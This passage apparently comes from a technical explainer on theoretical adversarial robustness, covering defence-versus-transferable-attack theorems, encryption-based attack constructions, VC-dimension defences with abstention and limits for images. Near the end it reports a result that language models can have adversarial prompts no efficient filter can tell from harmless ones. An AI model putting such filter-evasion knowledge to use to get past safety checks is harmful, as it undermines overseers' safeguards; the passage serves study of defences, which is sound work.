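Głuch and colleagues turn this into the rule of thumb that a defender with about $T^2$ computation can withstand an attacker with $T$, if the task has a defence at all. That is far too much computation for a real developer. The attacker in the earlier threat-model statement had 500 GPU-hours, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations at $10^{13}$ operations per second. Squaring this gives about $3 \times 10^{38}$ operations, which would take the same GPU about $10^{18}$ years. The rule only describes what is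 sufficient, and nobody has shown that defences for classifiers need the square.

The theorem's guarantees are also weak. A defence counts if it leaves ordinary batches alone with probability 13/24 and lets an attack through with probability at most 11/24. Deciding by coin flip whether to raise the alarm would give 12/24 for both. The transferable attack only has to succeed with probability 3/24.

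*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a follow-up, improves these numbers and removes the watermark case from the theorem. That case is unnecessary because a watermark's queries are a transferable attack. They fool every small defender who has the model, so they also fool small defenders who don't. Every learnable classification task therefore has a defence or a transferable attack if the stronger side has about the square of its opponent's resources.

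Suppose a small circuit can learn a task to within 1% error. One possibility is that an attack exists that makes every small defender wrong at least 10% of the time, while each defender flags the attack's inputs almost exactly as often as ordinary ones. The other is that a defence exists that either gets less than 25% of an attacker's inputs wrong or flags them at a different rate from ordinary inputs. But the guaranteed difference in flagging rates is only 0.00005. If the defender flags about half of ordinary inputs, detecting that difference would take about 400 million inputs from the attacker.

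### An attack hidden by encryption

To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues built a task around fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. A defender can run a classifier on an encrypted input and get the correct encrypted output, but can't read the input or the output without the secret key.

The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre separates the two classes. Half of the inputs are readable and half are encrypted, along with their labels. The attack works like this:

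1. Use about $1/\epsilon$ examples to estimate where the line is.
2. Choose points very close to the estimated line and encrypt them.
3. Mix them with ordinary readable points in the usual proportion, and submit the batch.

The defender can't tell that the encrypted points are unusually close to the line, but can still classify them as accurately as their knowledge of the line's position allows. With about $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, a defender misclassifies at least roughly a $10\epsilon^2$ fraction of ordinary points, and the attacker concentrates on the region where these errors occur.

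For $\epsilon = 1\%$, the defender would get 0.1% of ordinary points wrong, but about 10% of the encrypted points in the attack. That is 5% of the whole batch, well above the 2% limit. The attacker needed about 100 examples and the defender had 10,000. (This ignores most of the constants, and the actual proof needs a much smaller $\epsilon$.)

The attack requires both encrypted and unencrypted inputs. If all of them were encrypted, the attacker wouldn't know which points were near the line. If none were encrypted, the defender could see that too many were near it.

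This task isn't strictly classification, because a label can be encrypted in many valid ways. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss found a simpler example that is strictly classification and uses ordinary public-key encryption. Each input contains a readable bit and an encrypted bit, and the encrypted bit is the true label. The two bits always match in ordinary data, so a model that outputs the readable bit is perfectly accurate on that data. The attacker chooses the two bits independently. No efficient defender can tell whether they match, so any such defender is wrong about half the time.

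The same method can make any classification task vulnerable. Every ordinary input has an encrypted 0 attached, and replacing it with an encrypted 1 reverses the correct label. An attacker could then target a photograph classifier built this way by changing only the attached code, not the picture.

### Tasks simple enough to defend

The positive result depends on how flexible the possible labelling rules are. VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every combination of labels. For example, rules that each mark one interval on a line as positive can label two points in all four ways, but can't make the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative, so their VC dimension is 2.

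Głuch and colleagues prove that a task has a defence against attackers of any size if the correct rule comes from a class of bounded VC dimension. The computation the defence needs grows only polynomially with the VC dimension and $1/\epsilon$.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss consider a simple case where an input is positive if it is at or above a hidden threshold. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 999, the highest negative example the defender has seen is 400, and the lowest positive one is 411. The threshold could be anywhere from 401 to 411, so the defender flags inputs from 401 to 410. The defender's model can only be wrong in that range, so every input it misclassifies is flagged, however much computation the attacker used to find it. But the defender also flags 1% of ordinary inputs.

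Głuch and colleagues note that standard learning bounds are ineffective for neural networks because these networks can represent a very rich class of functions.

### Refusing to answer

The defence for limited VC dimension builds on *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020). The classifier in that paper may abstain on individual inputs, and it receives the whole unlabelled test batch before classifying any of it. For classes of limited VC dimension, it makes few errors on any batch and rarely abstains on ordinary data. This holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and unlimited computing power.

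*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires both abilities. In the interval example, if all 1,000 training examples are negative, a short positive interval could still lie in the gap between any two neighbouring examples. If the attacker puts 100 test inputs into one gap, the classifier can only guess their labels, so it has to be able to abstain.

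But if the classifier received the inputs one at a time, it would have to abstain on nearly all of them, since almost every input lies in some gap. A whole batch also shows how the inputs are distributed. Ordinary inputs spread across many gaps, and a hidden interval could cover only the few in one of them, so the classifier can safely label them all negative. If the inputs in a batch crowd into one gap, it abstains.

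Under attack, the classifier may abstain on the entire batch, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a service from working.

*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, 2021) restores a limit on how far the attacker may change each input. Under that limit, the number of examples needed grows linearly with the VC dimension for a learner that sees the test batch, but exponentially for existing methods that fix the model in advance.

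### Attackers with limited computing power

Another approach relies on the attacker's limited computation. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), Garg, Jha and colleagues use digital signatures to build classifiers that are robust against all polynomial-time attackers (those whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input size), on tasks where no classifier is robust against unlimited attackers. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Adversarial examples exist for these classifiers, but no polynomial-time attacker can find them. Copy risk can be lower than worst-case risk for the same reason.

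Limits on computation can hurt the defender too. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss cite work by Bubeck and others on tasks where a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it.

They also show that the timing of the defender's computation can matter. They construct a task in which every input has a level, and a valid answer to an input at level 10,000 must be at level 10,100 or higher. Each level takes one more step of a calculation that nobody can speed up by running parts of it in parallel.

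A model fixed in advance can give valid answers only up to some level. The attacker finds that limit by feeding the model's answers back into it until one is wrong, then encrypts the last valid answer to hide its level and submits it. A defender who is allowed to compute after seeing the input can start from the level the input has already reached and do the remaining steps.

This is a formal argument for defences that work on the input when it arrives, such as purification. But Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss report that when Croce and others tested real defences of this kind in 2022, none improved on a fixed model.

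### Images and language models

These theorems define a successful defence differently from a robustness test with a perturbation budget. An image altered within 8/255 is close to its original but may contain a noise pattern that a detector can recognise. A defender who flagged every such image would have a sound defence in this theory, even if the model itself had zero robust accuracy. The theory also allows attacks made of entirely new images, which certified robustness doesn't cover.

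The known transferable attacks also depend on encryption deliberately built into the task. Głuch and colleagues prove that any transferable attack implies a pair of distributions that are easy to sample and statistically far apart, but that circuits of limited size can't distinguish. Such pairs are a building block of cryptography, so the attacks' dependence on encryption isn't entirely accidental. Natural photographs might contain something similar, but these results give no reason to think so.

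A result for language models is closer to practice. Ball and others showed in 2025, according to Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, that concrete language models can have adversarial prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. This result concerns separate filters and doesn't show that one prompt would fool every model.

The result that a task has either a defence or a transferable attack may not apply to language models. Its proof assumes that when two answers differ, at least one is wrong, but two different translations of a sentence can both be right. The task with levels, where inputs also have many valid answers, has neither a defence fixed in advance nor a transferable attack when the stronger side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic. Whether a larger advantage would always produce one or the other is an open question.

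Even for an image classifier, the theorem doesn't determine which of the two exists. Finding out by brute force would mean comparing every possible attacker with every possible defender, and the proof's upper limit on the number of circuits with only 100 gates is about $10^{448}$. A developer whose defence fails learns something about that defence, but very little about whether the task has a better one.
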